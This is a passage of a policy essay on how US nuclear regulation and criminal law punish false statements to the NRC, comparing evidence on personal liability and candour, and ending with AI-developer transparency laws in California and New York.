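The Commission rejected several of the opponents' other arguments. NEI and a law firm, Hogan Lovells, argued that the law on deliberate ignorance was too unsettled because the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, had doubted whether a person who avoids knowing something can be said to know it. The Commission answered that every other federal circuit had accepted the concept more fully. It also denied that it had considered and rejected deliberate ignorance in 1991.

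The practical objection has some merit. Geisen's case took more than four years under the existing standard, and a further argument over why he hadn't watched the videos would not have shortened it. But the prediction that such cases would be rare rests on weak evidence. The rule had never covered deliberate ignorance, so NRC staff had little reason to look for it or bring cases that depended on it. The Commission's third reason also holds only if the tribunal is willing to infer knowledge from circumstantial evidence. The majority in Geisen's case had a great deal of such evidence and did not infer knowledge from it.

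### The manager who doesn't open the report

Suppose a maintenance manager has to sign a letter telling the NRC that all of a plant's backup pumps passed their annual tests. An engineer mentions that one pump was shaking badly, then emails her the test report and asks her to read it before she signs. She thinks the pump probably failed its test, and it did, but she deletes the email unopened, tells the engineer not to bring it up again until next month, and signs the letter.

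The company has broken the accuracy rule, and the violation is more severe because a manager showed at least careless disregard for the truth. The manager meets both parts of the *Global-Tech* test, but under the current misconduct rule the NRC must show that she knew the letter was false. Many judges would infer from the deleted email that she did. But if a judge believes that she was never sure, the judge has to clear her of knowingly giving false information. She would then be better off than a manager who read the report and signed anyway, although both left the NRC relying on a pump that didn't work.

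The NRC could still act if the manager knew that a plant procedure required her to read the test reports before signing, as with the technician who skipped copying down the valve's tag number. A company can prevent such a case by keeping its sign-off forms vague. Prosecutors could also charge the manager, since most federal courts let a jury treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

The 2014 proposal would not have covered a more careful manager, who tells her staff from the start to send her only one-line summaries. The summary says that testing is complete, and she signs the letter. She does not suspect a problem with any particular pump, so her conduct does not meet the first part of the test, even if she set up the system because she preferred not to hear bad news. The NRC could still penalise her company for the false letter.

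## What do sworn statements and criminal law add?

The jury convicted Geisen under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a general law against lying to the federal government. That law also covers unsworn statements, so prosecutors did not have to show that he had sworn to anything. Nuclear law still requires an oath on many documents that companies send the NRC. The oath means that a named person vouches for each document, but it adds little to the punishment for a lie.

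### Which documents need an oath

Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act requires reactor licence applications, and statements made in connection with them, to be made under oath or affirmation (the non-religious equivalent of an oath). It also lets the NRC demand further written statements until the licence expires.

10 CFR 50.30(b) requires the applicant or a "duly authorized officer" to sign every licence application and amendment under oath. Part 53, as republished by CustomsMobile, has the same requirement. Under 10 CFR 50.54(f), the NRC can demand sworn answers to help it decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. According to the NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Under Oath or Affirmation*, staff may do this when they have identified a potential health, safety or environmental problem at one or more plants.

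The NRC's *Requirements for Oath or Affirmation* (2001) explains that the oath also covers answers to reviewers' questions if the staff will rely on them to approve or reject a licence change. But a company doesn't have to swear to a request for an exemption from a rule unless the Commission tells it to. This is an odd gap, since a false statement in an exemption request could do as much harm as one in a request for a licence amendment.

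Routine plant records don't need an oath either. Guards who initial fire-watch logs and technicians who sign test sheets aren't swearing that the entries are accurate.

### What the signature changes

The NRC says the oath is mainly meant to make signers more aware of their legal obligation to tell the truth. In 2001 the signer was typically a site vice president, who swore in front of a notary. The NRC pointed out that the vice president could instead sign a standard declaration "under penalty of perjury", which needs no notary.

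An officer who has to swear that a letter is true has good reason to ask who checked it, and a careful officer might want to see the inspection sheet behind each number. But this checking depends on the people who do it. At Davis-Besse, Goyal signed off on a letter that he doubted.

The oath also exposes the signer to prosecution for perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under 18 U.S.C. 1621, but Section 1001 already carries the same maximum without requiring an oath. Perjury requires that the signer did not believe the statement, so a vice president who trusted mistaken engineers has not committed it. The three people whom the grand jury indicted over Davis-Besse all ranked below the officers who usually swear to such letters.

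The NRC accepts a signature from anyone with written authority from senior management, provided the company keeps a list of authorized signers that inspectors can see. This lets a company choose signers who know more about the facts, which probably helps accuracy, but it also lets senior executives keep their own names off the document.

An oath also does not make an evasive answer clearer. Ben Hayes, who directed the Office of Investigations, gave an example in 1987 Senate testimony that the NRC later released. In January 1986, the agency asked TVA whether quality assurance at Watts Bar, then still under construction, met NRC requirements. A plain "no" might have stopped the work. In March, TVA's manager of nuclear power replied that he had found no "pervasive" breakdown. An officer could swear to that sentence with a fairly clear conscience, because its truth depends on what "pervasive"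 means.

The oath matters more for spoken statements, because under the NRC's 1987 policy a reckless spoken falsehood counted as a "material false statement" only if the speaker was under oath.

### Two criminal statutes

Section 1001 has four elements, which the Sixth Circuit's *Introduction to False Statements Instructions* (2026) and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements of 18 U.S.C. § 1001* set out between them:

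1. The person makes a false statement, uses a document they know to be false, or conceals a fact by a "trick, scheme, or device".
2. The statement or the concealed fact is material.
3. The person acts knowingly and willfully.
4. The matter is within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government.

The fourth element doesn't require the lie to be told to the government. The Mistras employees' false certificates fell under section 1001 because the NRC had jurisdiction over the use of the test equipment at nuclear plants.

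The third element is narrower than the NRC's idea of willfulness, which includes careless disregard. In criminal law, "willfully" usually means the person knew the conduct was unlawful.

Section 1001 also applies to the regulator's own staff, whom neither NRC rule covers. Gregory Croon, a former senior resident inspector, pleaded guilty to making false statements in NRC inspection reports, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Former U.S. NRC Senior Resident Inspector Found Guilty of Making False Statements*.

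The other statute, section 223 of the Atomic Energy Act, is specific to nuclear law. Part (a), which the U.S. Code's *Violation of sections* reproduces, makes it a crime to willfully violate the Act, or a regulation or order that the NRC issued under some of its powers. The NRC based both the accuracy rule and the misconduct rule partly on those powers, so a willful breach of either can be a crime.

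Part (b) covers directors, officers and employees of firms that build reactors or supply their components. It applies if they knowingly and willfully cause a violation that seriously impairs a basic component, or could have done so "if undetected" (FindLaw). This somewhat supports NEI's argument about the limits of the misconduct rule, because Congress named suppliers' employees here when it wanted to reach them.

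| Provision | Who it covers | State of mind | Oath needed? | Standard of proof | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rule (50.9) | Licensees and applicants | None required | No | More likely than not | Up to $372,240 per violation per day, or an order against the licence |
| Misconduct rule (50.5) | Licensees, applicants, contractors, suppliers and their employees | Actual knowledge | No | More likely than not | Notice of violation or a ban, normally five years at most |
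| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Anyone | Knowing and willful | No | Beyond reasonable doubt | Five years in prison |
| Section 223(a) | Anyone who breaks the Act or certain NRC rules or orders | Willful | No | Beyond reasonable doubt | Two years in prison and $5,000 |
| Section 223(b) | Staff of firms that build or supply reactors | Knowing and willful | No | Beyond reasonable doubt | Two years in prison or $25,000 a day, or both |
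| Perjury (18 U.S.C. 1621) | Whoever swears to the statement | Does not believe it | Yes | Beyond reasonable doubt | Five years in prison |

Courts can impose more than the $5,000 fine in section 223(a), which is much smaller than the civil maximum for a company. A general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, lets them fine an individual up to $250,000 for a felony and a company up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

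### How often do cases reach court?

The NRC's annual reports on investigations show that convictions are rare, but they don't count the cases referred to prosecutors, so nobody can calculate from them what share of referrals succeed. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2024* counts 48 closed investigations, 11 of them into suspected false statements, and describes two successful prosecutions with a total of three defendants. In fiscal 2025 the NRC closed 62 investigations and mentioned one prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act, probably one of the same two cases.

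Earlier years look similar. In fiscal 2018 the NRC conducted 174 investigations. Prosecutors accepted "several" of the cases, and courts sentenced two people for falsifying documents. The National Law Review noted only one guilty plea among the cases that investigators closed in fiscal 2016.

Prosecutions take so long that it would be a mistake to divide one year's convictions by the same year's investigations. The NRC referred a case in Hawaii, which it lists as APINDE, in July 2019. A grand jury indicted the defendant in November 2021 for false statements, obstruction, bank fraud and violations of the Atomic Energy Act. The defendant pleaded guilty to one Atomic Energy Act count in September 2024 and was sentenced in January 2025, five and a half years after the referral, to two years of probation, including six months of home confinement.

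The NRC can act faster on its own. In November 2023 its investigators concluded that a manager at Titan Inspections had told a radiographer to work without the second qualified person that the rules require. In December 2024 the agency barred the manager for three years. For someone who makes a living in the industry, the ban could easily be harsher than the probation in Hawaii.

### Why prosecutors turned down North Anna

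Prosecutors seldom publish their reasons for declining a case, but those for North Anna became public. In May 1977 Bradford Whitman, a Justice Department lawyer, recommended against prosecuting VEPCO under section 1001 for failing to disclose the fault. POGO quoted his memorandum at length in a letter to the NRC after an earthquake shook the plant in 2011.

Whitman's main difficulty was the regulator's own behaviour. Its project director and two government geologists from different agencies had confirmed the fault at the site in June 1973. Yet as of 20 July, the staff did not intend to ask the licensing board to reopen its hearings. Whitman wrote that at a trial, VEPCO would call "virtually the entire Office of Regulation" to testify that they had known about the fault and decided not to halt construction.

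The agency reported in March 1974 that its first inquiry had found no violations. The Justice Department complained in its memorandum that the investigators had not even interviewed the main VEPCO staff, according to questions Senator Gary Hart sent the NRC in October 1977. Whitman called the agency's conduct "ill-considered and inept" at best, and wrote that he deeply regretted that criminal sanctions might not be possible.

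The regulator's knowledge in mid-1973 is a weak legal defence to a company's earlier false statement, but a strong defence in practice. Few juries would find beyond reasonable doubt that a company had deceived an agency whose own staff then kept the same fact from the licensing board.

None of this prevented the civil fine, which did not depend on what VEPCO knew. The Fourth Circuit refused to add Whitman's memorandum to the record, calling it irrelevant (*Virginia Electric & Power Company v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1978).

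### The NRC's reluctance to refer

The number of prosecutions also depends on which cases the NRC refers to the Justice Department. Hayes told the Senate that people in the industry and at the NRC wanted to "decriminalize" his office's investigations. His main example was the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, where his office had investigated false statements about fire protection and sent the case directly to the Justice Department.

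The commissioners then voted 3 to 2 that the company had made a material false statement, and 3 to 2 that it had not done so willfully. They discussed whether they could "unrefer" the case. The Justice Department still obtained indictments of the utility and some of its officials, but a court dismissed them because the time limit had expired.

After that dispute, Hayes had to send a report to the NRC's lawyers before he could refer it to the Justice Department, and to the commissioners as well if it involved a false statement. A new review board also began screening requests for investigations. His office received 8 requests in the board's first five months, compared with 42 in a similar period a year earlier. Hayes was fighting for his office's independence, so his account is one-sided, but the drop is too large to dismiss. An agreement between the NRC and the Justice Department has governed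 referrals since November 1988.

### V.C. Summer

The longest prison sentences for lying about a nuclear plant came from a different kind of case. SCANA, a South Carolina utility, was building two reactors at its V.C. Summer site with Westinghouse as the main contractor. The project cost $9 billion and never produced electricity, SCETV reported.

SCANA's executives knew that the reactor project was in trouble. An independent report the company commissioned in 2015 estimated that the reactors would take more than 22 years to finish. The executives fought to remove that estimate from the copy sent to Santee Cooper, the state-owned utility with a 45% stake, according to prosecutors cited by MarketBeat (2021). In late 2016 they learned that delays had put up to $2.2 billion in federal tax credits at risk, and withheld this from regulators. Their false statements helped the company raise its customers'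 bills.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourth and Final V.C. Summer Executive Sentenced for Misconduct* gives the results for the four executives:

| Executive | Position | Offence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Marsh | Chief executive, SCANA | Conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud | Two years in prison, $5 million |
| Stephen Byrne | Executive vice president, SCANA | Conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud | 15 months in prison, over $1 million |
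| Jeffrey Benjamin | Senior vice president, Westinghouse | Causing a publicly traded company to keep false records | A year and a day in prison, $100,000 |
| Carl Churchman | Project director, Westinghouse | Lying to federal investigators | Six months of home detention |

All four pleaded guilty. Benjamin originally faced 16 counts, including securities fraud, according to the American Nuclear Society's *First prison sentence meted out in Summer failure*. SCANA and a subsidiary also settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, for $137.5 million. That sum included a $25 million civil penalty, more than four times what the NRC fined FirstEnergy over Davis-Besse.

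The Justice Department credited the FBI, the SEC and state authorities with the investigation, but not the NRC. That makes sense, because the NRC's job is safety, and a reactor can be years late and still be safe. A false completion date matters a great deal to investors and to the officials who set electricity prices, but it would seldom influence an NRC decision, so it would seldom be material under the accuracy rule.

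Benjamin's conviction resembles a case under the misconduct rule. He had failed to give SCANA truthful information, which enabled its executives to deceive others, much as a supplier's false certificate leads a plant to mislead the NRC. Unlike a misconduct-rule case, this one also reached the chief executive who benefited from the deception. Fraud law probably reaches chief executives more easily because they deal with investors and price regulators themselves, while many people usually handle a safety letter.

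The judge who sentenced Benjamin said she wanted to deter other executives who might expect to get away with "simply writing a check", as News From The States paraphrased her. But the fraud charges depended on money. Mail and wire fraud require a scheme to obtain money or property, and securities law protects people who trade a company's shares. A plant operator that hides a failed pump test may not have cheated anyone out of money or property or misled investors, even though the lie is more dangerous than a false completion date.

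## Does personal liability make people more candid or less?

Personal liability can make people more candid or less. A technician who could be barred for five years over a false signature has a strong reason not to write one. But he also has a reason to keep quiet about an honest mistake that might look deliberate, to put less in writing, or to work in another industry.

Liability also gives junior staff an excuse to refuse. "I could lose my career over this" is easier to tell a foreman than "you are asking me to lie". The excuse doesn't always work. At Sequoyah in 2012, two decades after the NRC adopted the misconduct rule, foremen asked for and received false signatures.

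### An engineer with a wrong reading

Suppose an engineer discovers that she wrote down the wrong pump reading by mistake last month. Next week she has to sign a sheet confirming the reading for a letter to the NRC. She can admit the mistake now, or she can sign the sheet, which would be a deliberate lie.

Measure each sanction in months of lost pay. Owning up costs her the sanction for the mistake, less any leniency. Signing costs her nothing unless someone finds out, in which case she pays for both the mistake and the lie. On money alone, she should own up if

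sanction for the mistake, after leniency < chance of detection × (full sanction for the mistake + sanction for the lie)

| Situation | Sanction for the mistake | Sanction for the lie | Chance of detection | Cost of owning up | Expected cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only her employer punishes her | 2 | 6 | 10% | 2 | 0.8 |
| The regulator also bars liars | 2 | 30 | 10% | 2 | 3.2 |
| The regulator punishes honest mistakes too | 12 | 30 | 10% | 12 | 4.2 |
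| Same, with three-quarters off for owning up | 12 | 30 | 10% | 3 | 4.2 |
| Same, but lies are harder to detect | 12 | 30 | 2% | 3 | 0.84 |

A ban for lying leaves people better off telling the truth, but only if the chance of detection is above 6.25%. Punishing the original mistake as well once again makes lying the better option for them, even though the penalty for lying hasn't changed. Leniency can fix this, but if the chance of detection is only 2%, it has to cancel more than 93% of the sanction.

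Few engineers would decide this way. Many would own up because it is right, and some would stay quiet out of embarrassment. The numbers also leave out the earlier choice of whether to recheck the reading. If honest mistakes are heavily penalized, an engineer is safer not rechecking.

### Three rounds of argument at the NRC

In 1987 the argument was mainly about companies. The NRC received 23 comments on the accuracy rule, and Chilk records that most commenters who discussed the "material false statement" label wanted to keep it for cases with an element of intent. Only a few thought the harsher label would encourage reporting. Several others expected cautious companies to flood the agency with information, because the two-day duty to notify did not define "significant". The NRC replied that the standard was clear enough, but the worry is still reasonable because a warning is easy to miss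 among hundreds of defensive reports.

In its 1990 proposal on misconduct, the NRC predicted that orders against individuals would deter wrongdoing and improve the quality of work, according to the text attached to Evans. The agency also planned to consider a wrongdoer's attitude, including whether the person had admitted doing wrong.

A committee of the Association of the Bar of the City of New York objected to this in *Proposed NRC Rules on Willful Misconduct by Nonlicensees* (1990). It argued that someone who honestly believes he did nothing wrong should be free to say so, and that punishing a "bad attitude" could discourage people from expressing legitimate technical views. For example, an engineer accused of misreporting a stress calculation may think the NRC has the engineering wrong. The committee also objected that the proposal allowed orders with no time limit, even though they affected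 people's livelihoods.

The objection points to a real problem with leniency. Rewarding people who volunteer a mistake before anyone asks brings out new information, but rewarding a confession after an accusation mostly saves the agency work and pressures innocent people to confess. The NRC still considers attitude when it decides on a sanction, so the problem remains.

In the 1991 final rule, the NRC acknowledged another criticism, that a broad rule might discourage people from doing nuclear work, and it removed careless disregard from the rule.

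In 2014 the agency proposed to extend the rule to deliberate ignorance, an idea it dropped the next year. The most detailed case against the extension came from NEI's general counsel, Ginsberg (2014), in *NEI Comments on Proposed Changes to Deliberate Misconduct and Immediate Effectives Rules*. She made three predictions about behaviour:

- People would be less willing to take jobs in the industry, because they might be punished for mere carelessness.
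- Company officers would protect themselves by documenting why they trusted every fact they had not verified. The files behind each submission would "grow exponentially", with no gain in safety.
- Investigators would use hindsight. They would see a missed warning sign and conclude that an experienced person must have chosen to ignore it.

Ginsberg also argued that the extra deterrence was unnecessary because the NRC already referred substantiated willful wrongdoing to the Justice Department. If the agency went ahead, she wanted it to exempt ordinary reasons for not knowing something, such as unexpected travel or a meeting that someone else had cancelled.

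The prediction about hindsight is the most convincing of the three. Even after a five-day hearing, Geisen's judges could not agree on how much he had taken in. The prediction about paperwork is weaker, because an accuracy rule is meant to produce some of the extra checking. Having to write down why she trusts a figure may lead an officer to doubt it. On recruitment, Ginsberg gave no figures for people who had turned down or left nuclear jobs because of the existing rule, which had by then been in force for more than 22 years.

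Her letter also contains a small example of how liability reduces candour. She asked the NRC to make clear that a person contesting an immediately effective ban need not testify, and that the presiding officer should not hold this silence against them. That protection is fair to someone facing what one judge in Geisen's case called a "career death sentence", but it means that the person who knows most about an event may say nothing about it while the case is open.

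### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has the closest evidence on what happens when a regulator protects people who report errors. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report errors to the agency that could ground them. A pilot who breaks a rule inadvertently and reports it to NASA within ten days can still be found in violation, but the FAA waives the fine or suspension. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report.

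The system has collected more than two million reports, but that total doesn't show how many pilots would have reported without protection. A change of law in Denmark gives some idea. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) describes a 2001 law that made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. Reports to the Danish air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

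An increase that large is hard to dismiss, but protection was not the only change, and there was no comparison group. The law also made it an offence not to report, and the service encouraged controllers to report minor events they would previously have ignored. Denmark combined a duty to report with protection for reporting, so its success is not evidence for removing liability altogether.

Detection seems to matter in aviation the way the engineer's example suggests. In the 1980s the FAA installed software that automatically flagged aircraft flying too close together. *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (Tamuz, 1987) found that voluntary reports of such events then rose. The waiver was now worth having because a computer was likely to catch the error anyway.

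Nuclear plants resemble aviation in that trained staff follow written procedures and accidents are rare. The comparison works best for operators' rounds and fire watches, where a door reader does much the same job as the FAA's software. It is weaker for a flawed computer simulation like Maine Yankee's, which no sensor would detect. These studies also count reports without measuring whether the reports were accurate or whether flying became safer as a result.

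### Doctors and the word "error"

*US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients* (Gallagher, Waterman, Garbutt and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors and found broadly similar attitudes in the two countries, although American doctors face a much greater risk of being sued. If fear of liability were the main obstacle to candour, Canadian doctors should be far more open. Across both countries, 98% of doctors supported telling patients about serious errors, and their support for disclosure was not associated with how likely they thought a lawsuit was.

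Stated attitudes are weak evidence of candor, however. In *Choosing Your Words Carefully* (2006), the same group gave doctors descriptions of serious errors and asked what they would tell the patient. Only 42% would explicitly mention an error, while 56% would mention the harm but not the error. Doctors were also more forthcoming about errors the patient was likely to notice, with 51% willing to admit an obvious error and 32% a less obvious one.

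This fits the logic of detection, but it doesn't prove that fear of lawsuits caused the difference, because shame would have the same effect. The studies also relied on what doctors said they would do. The lawsuits those doctors had in mind were over the error itself, whereas the NRC's misconduct rule punishes deliberate falsehood. Malpractice law is therefore closer to the third row of the engineer's table than to the second.

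Admitting errors does not necessarily increase liability. The University of Michigan's health system began to disclose errors and offer compensation in the early 2000s. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme can't account for the whole drop, but greater openness did not bring a surge in lawsuits. The health system paid the compensation, so individual doctors had much less to lose by being candid.

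### Executives who certify the accounts

Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required chief executives and chief financial officers of US public companies to personally certify their companies' financial reports. Willfully certifying a false report can bring up to 20 years in prison. The certification resembles the oath on a licence application but carries a much heavier penalty.

In the summer of 2002, the SEC introduced an early version of executive certification, ordering top executives of nearly 950 large companies to swear that their companies' accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that share prices did not react on average, whether or not executives certified on time. Either investors learned little from the certifications, or they had already worked out which companies to trust.

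*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examined company accounts from 1987 to 2005. After the Act, companies became less likely to inflate profits by adjusting accounting estimates, but more likely to do so by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These methods can mislead investors just as well, even though the resulting accounts are accurate. The study can't separate the effect of certification from the effects of the Act's other reforms or the shock of the Enron scandal. Still, it suggests that heavy penalties for false statements may lead people to mislead others with true statements instead.

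The Act's rules on internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, have a different problem. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) found that among companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, only a minority had disclosed the weakness beforehand. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found that after a correction, companies that had disclosed the weakness were more likely to be sued and to lose managers than companies that had not.

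Disclosing a weakness created evidence that managers had known about it. That gave them a reason not to disclose, which is the wrong incentive, and it probably matters more for candour than the maximum sentence does. An engineer who warns in writing that a pump may fail takes a similar risk if the company ignores the warning and the pump fails.

### Senior managers in British banks

Britain's Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If a breach occurs in a manager's area, regulators can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, without proving that the manager knew about it. The regime therefore goes well beyond the NRC's misconduct rule, which the NRC has rarely used against executives.

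*Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports a survey of firms by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two bodies that enforce the regime. About 95% said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence, because a bank has little to gain from telling its regulator that the regulator's main reform has failed. The survey also doesn't show whether banks became more honest with the authorities or just kept better files.

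The case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, better shows how far personal liability can reach. In 2018 regulators fined him £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority banned him from senior roles for recklessly approving a misleading letter to the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. Under a rule that covers recklessness, a regulator can hold a chief executive liable for a letter that someone else drafted. But Staley was unusually well placed to spot the errors because the letter concerned his own life, and few executives know a reactor's inspection history that well.

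### Just culture and its critics

Many safety specialists favour a "just culture", which is meant to keep people reporting without excusing everything. *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001) describes a version in which an organisation consoles people who make honest errors, coaches those who drift into risky habits, and punishes those who are reckless. The misconduct rule is more lenient, because it generally leaves employers to deal with recklessness.

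*Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (Wachter and Pronovost, 2009) argues that hospitals had become too forgiving. Doctors who persistently skipped hand washing knew the rule and had time to follow it, so the paper proposes penalties such as suspension. A guard who signs for patrols he hasn't walked is a similar case, because redesigning the log wouldn't make him honest.

Dekker (2007) argued in *Just Culture* that no clear line separates honest error from recklessness, and that what matters is who gets to draw it after the event. A manager or prosecutor who knows the outcome will tend to find the warning signs obvious. Ginsberg had a similar worry about investigators. Hindsight is less of a problem in cases of outright fabrication, because a person who invents a reading knows it is invented before anything goes wrong.

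### Palisades and the fear of one's own boss

Employees may fear punishment for telling the truth as well as for doing or saying something wrong. NRC (1996) warned that when workers believe a colleague has suffered for raising a concern, they become reluctant to raise their own. That can happen even if the belief is mistaken.

Between July and September 2026, inspectors interviewed staff and reviewed records at Palisades, a Michigan nuclear plant that its owner, Holtec, is preparing to restart. In *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), a letter dated 13 October, the NRC concluded that most employees felt free to raise safety concerns, but that those in supply chain and quality assurance hesitated to use all the available channels for fear of retaliation. The NRC calls this a chilled work environment, and its press office announced the document as a "Chilling Effect Letter" (NRC, 2026).

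The problem is particularly serious in these departments because their staff would be among the most likely to notice if a supplier's certificate were false. Supply chain staff deal with the companies that sell the plant its parts, and quality assurance staff check other people's work.

The inspectors found no violation of NRC requirements. Nothing in the letter suggests that anyone was afraid of the misconduct rule, and narrowing that rule would not have helped these employees. The plant's own systems for reporting problems already contained signs of trouble, but managers' responses had not worked. The NRC asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the letter, have an independent organisation assess the plant, and send a plan within 30 days. The NRC remained confident that the restart would be safe, partly because other staff independently verify work.

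In the engineer's example, retaliation adds to the cost of owning up. In the second row, honesty costs her two months' pay and lying costs 3.2 months' pay. If she also expects her boss's retaliation to cost her another two months' pay, honesty costs four and lying becomes cheaper. The regulator could make honesty the cheaper choice again by raising the penalty for lying, but she would then face threats from both the regulator and her boss. The shift manager at Watts Bar, who feared retaliation, was in roughly this position.

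Fear of a boss can also distort the numbers that managers see. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied medication errors in eight hospital units and found higher recorded error rates in units with more supportive nurse managers, most likely because nurses in those units were more willing to report errors. Eight units is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to treat a low number of reported problems as proof of safety.

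### Which features the evidence favours

The evidence is strongest for protected reporting. The increase in Danish reports is too large to be mostly noise, and pilots have used the American system for half a century. Both schemes keep reports confidential and do not protect deliberate wrongdoing. Immunity from the regulator doesn't stop a supervisor from retaliating, so for people worried about that, confidentiality matters at least as much.

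The case for giving credit for correction is nearly as strong. In the studies of company accounts, companies that disclosed weaknesses fared worse than those that hid them, which suggests what happens without such credit. The NRC already gives companies credit for prompt correction. To work for individuals, the credit has to be generous and predictable, especially for errors that nobody else is likely to find, and it should go to people who come forward before an investigation starts.

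Evidence for a knowledge threshold is more indirect, because none of these studies compared a rule that punishes only deliberate lies with one that also punishes recklessness. The argument for the threshold is that it keeps the sanction for an honest mistake low, so people have less to fear from admitting one, and that it leaves less room to judge them in hindsight. The drawback is that it gives individuals little legal reason to take care, a complaint Lieberman made about vendors, as RadWaste Monitor reported. For licensees, the accuracy rule partly makes up for this. The threshold is easiest to defend for technicians and engineers, because a plant's safety depends on their continuing to admit mistakes. It is harder to defend for the executive who approves the final letter, since the British rules hold such people liable without proof of knowledge and there is no good evidence yet that this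 has made banks less candid.

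## Which AI laws already forbid false statements about safety?

California bans AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and New York's ban takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union can fine developers that give its regulators incorrect or incomplete information. Each of these laws is narrower than the NRC's accuracy rule in some way, and no regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of them yet. The most prominent case so far, California's suit against OpenAI, relies on older, more general laws.

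### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about whether they are following their own frameworks.

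The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The ban therefore doesn't cover a false claim that a chatbot gives sound tax advice.

The ban exempts a developer that both sincerely believed what it said and had reasonable grounds for saying it. A developer that sincerely believed a claim it should have checked is not exempt. SB 53 therefore covers negligence and anything worse, while the accuracy rule also covers innocent errors.

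The two conditions are close to the ones that excused a consultant's opinion at North Anna, but SB 53 also applies them to plain statements of fact. VEPCO believed its statement that it knew of no faulting, so it could have argued a defence under SB 53. It might still have lost, because its site engineer had heard a geologist's warning, which may have made the statement unreasonable.

Legislators added the exception late. An analysis by the California Assembly lists it among several amendments that softened the bill, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. It applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but doesn't face this fine.

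The section also leaves "materially" undefined. The NRC judges materiality by what a reasonable member of its staff should consider, but most statements under SB 53 go to the public. A court would have to decide whose judgement counts, and a customer, an investor and a state official could easily care about different things.

### One wrong number under SB 53

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will do 100 hours of testing before each release. In its report on a new model, the developer states that the biologists did 100 hours, but they did 60.

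If the testing firm supplied the wrong total and two employees checked it against the firm's invoice, the statement was probably reasonable, and the exception applies. The same mistake in a letter to the NRC would break the accuracy rule. But the exception covers only false statements. The developer promised 100 hours and got 60, so it still failed to comply with its framework, a separate violation with the same maximum penalty.

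If a manager wrote 100 from memory without checking, the statement was honest but probably unreasonable, and the developer has also broken the ban.

The developer could avoid the problem by writing that outside experts tested the model "extensively". That is hard to prove false, like TVA's answer that it had found no "pervasive" breakdown at Watts Bar. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring a large developer's report to summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the summary can be short.

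Finally, suppose the false total appears only in the developer's internal test log. An NRC licensee would be in violation as soon as somebody made a material false entry in a required record. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for test logs. Its main record-keeping duty requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years. If an investigator arrives two years after a release, the logs behind an unredacted report may no longer exist.

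### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that the act now uses the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million.

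The law applies to developers that make their models available in New York, wherever they are based. It prohibits all frontier developers from making false or misleading statements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) and requires them to publish a basic report on each new model.

The higher maximum for repeat violations is useful because a developer that publishes several reports a year has many chances to repeat a false claim. But even $3 million is little for a company with billions in revenue.

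### The EU AI Act

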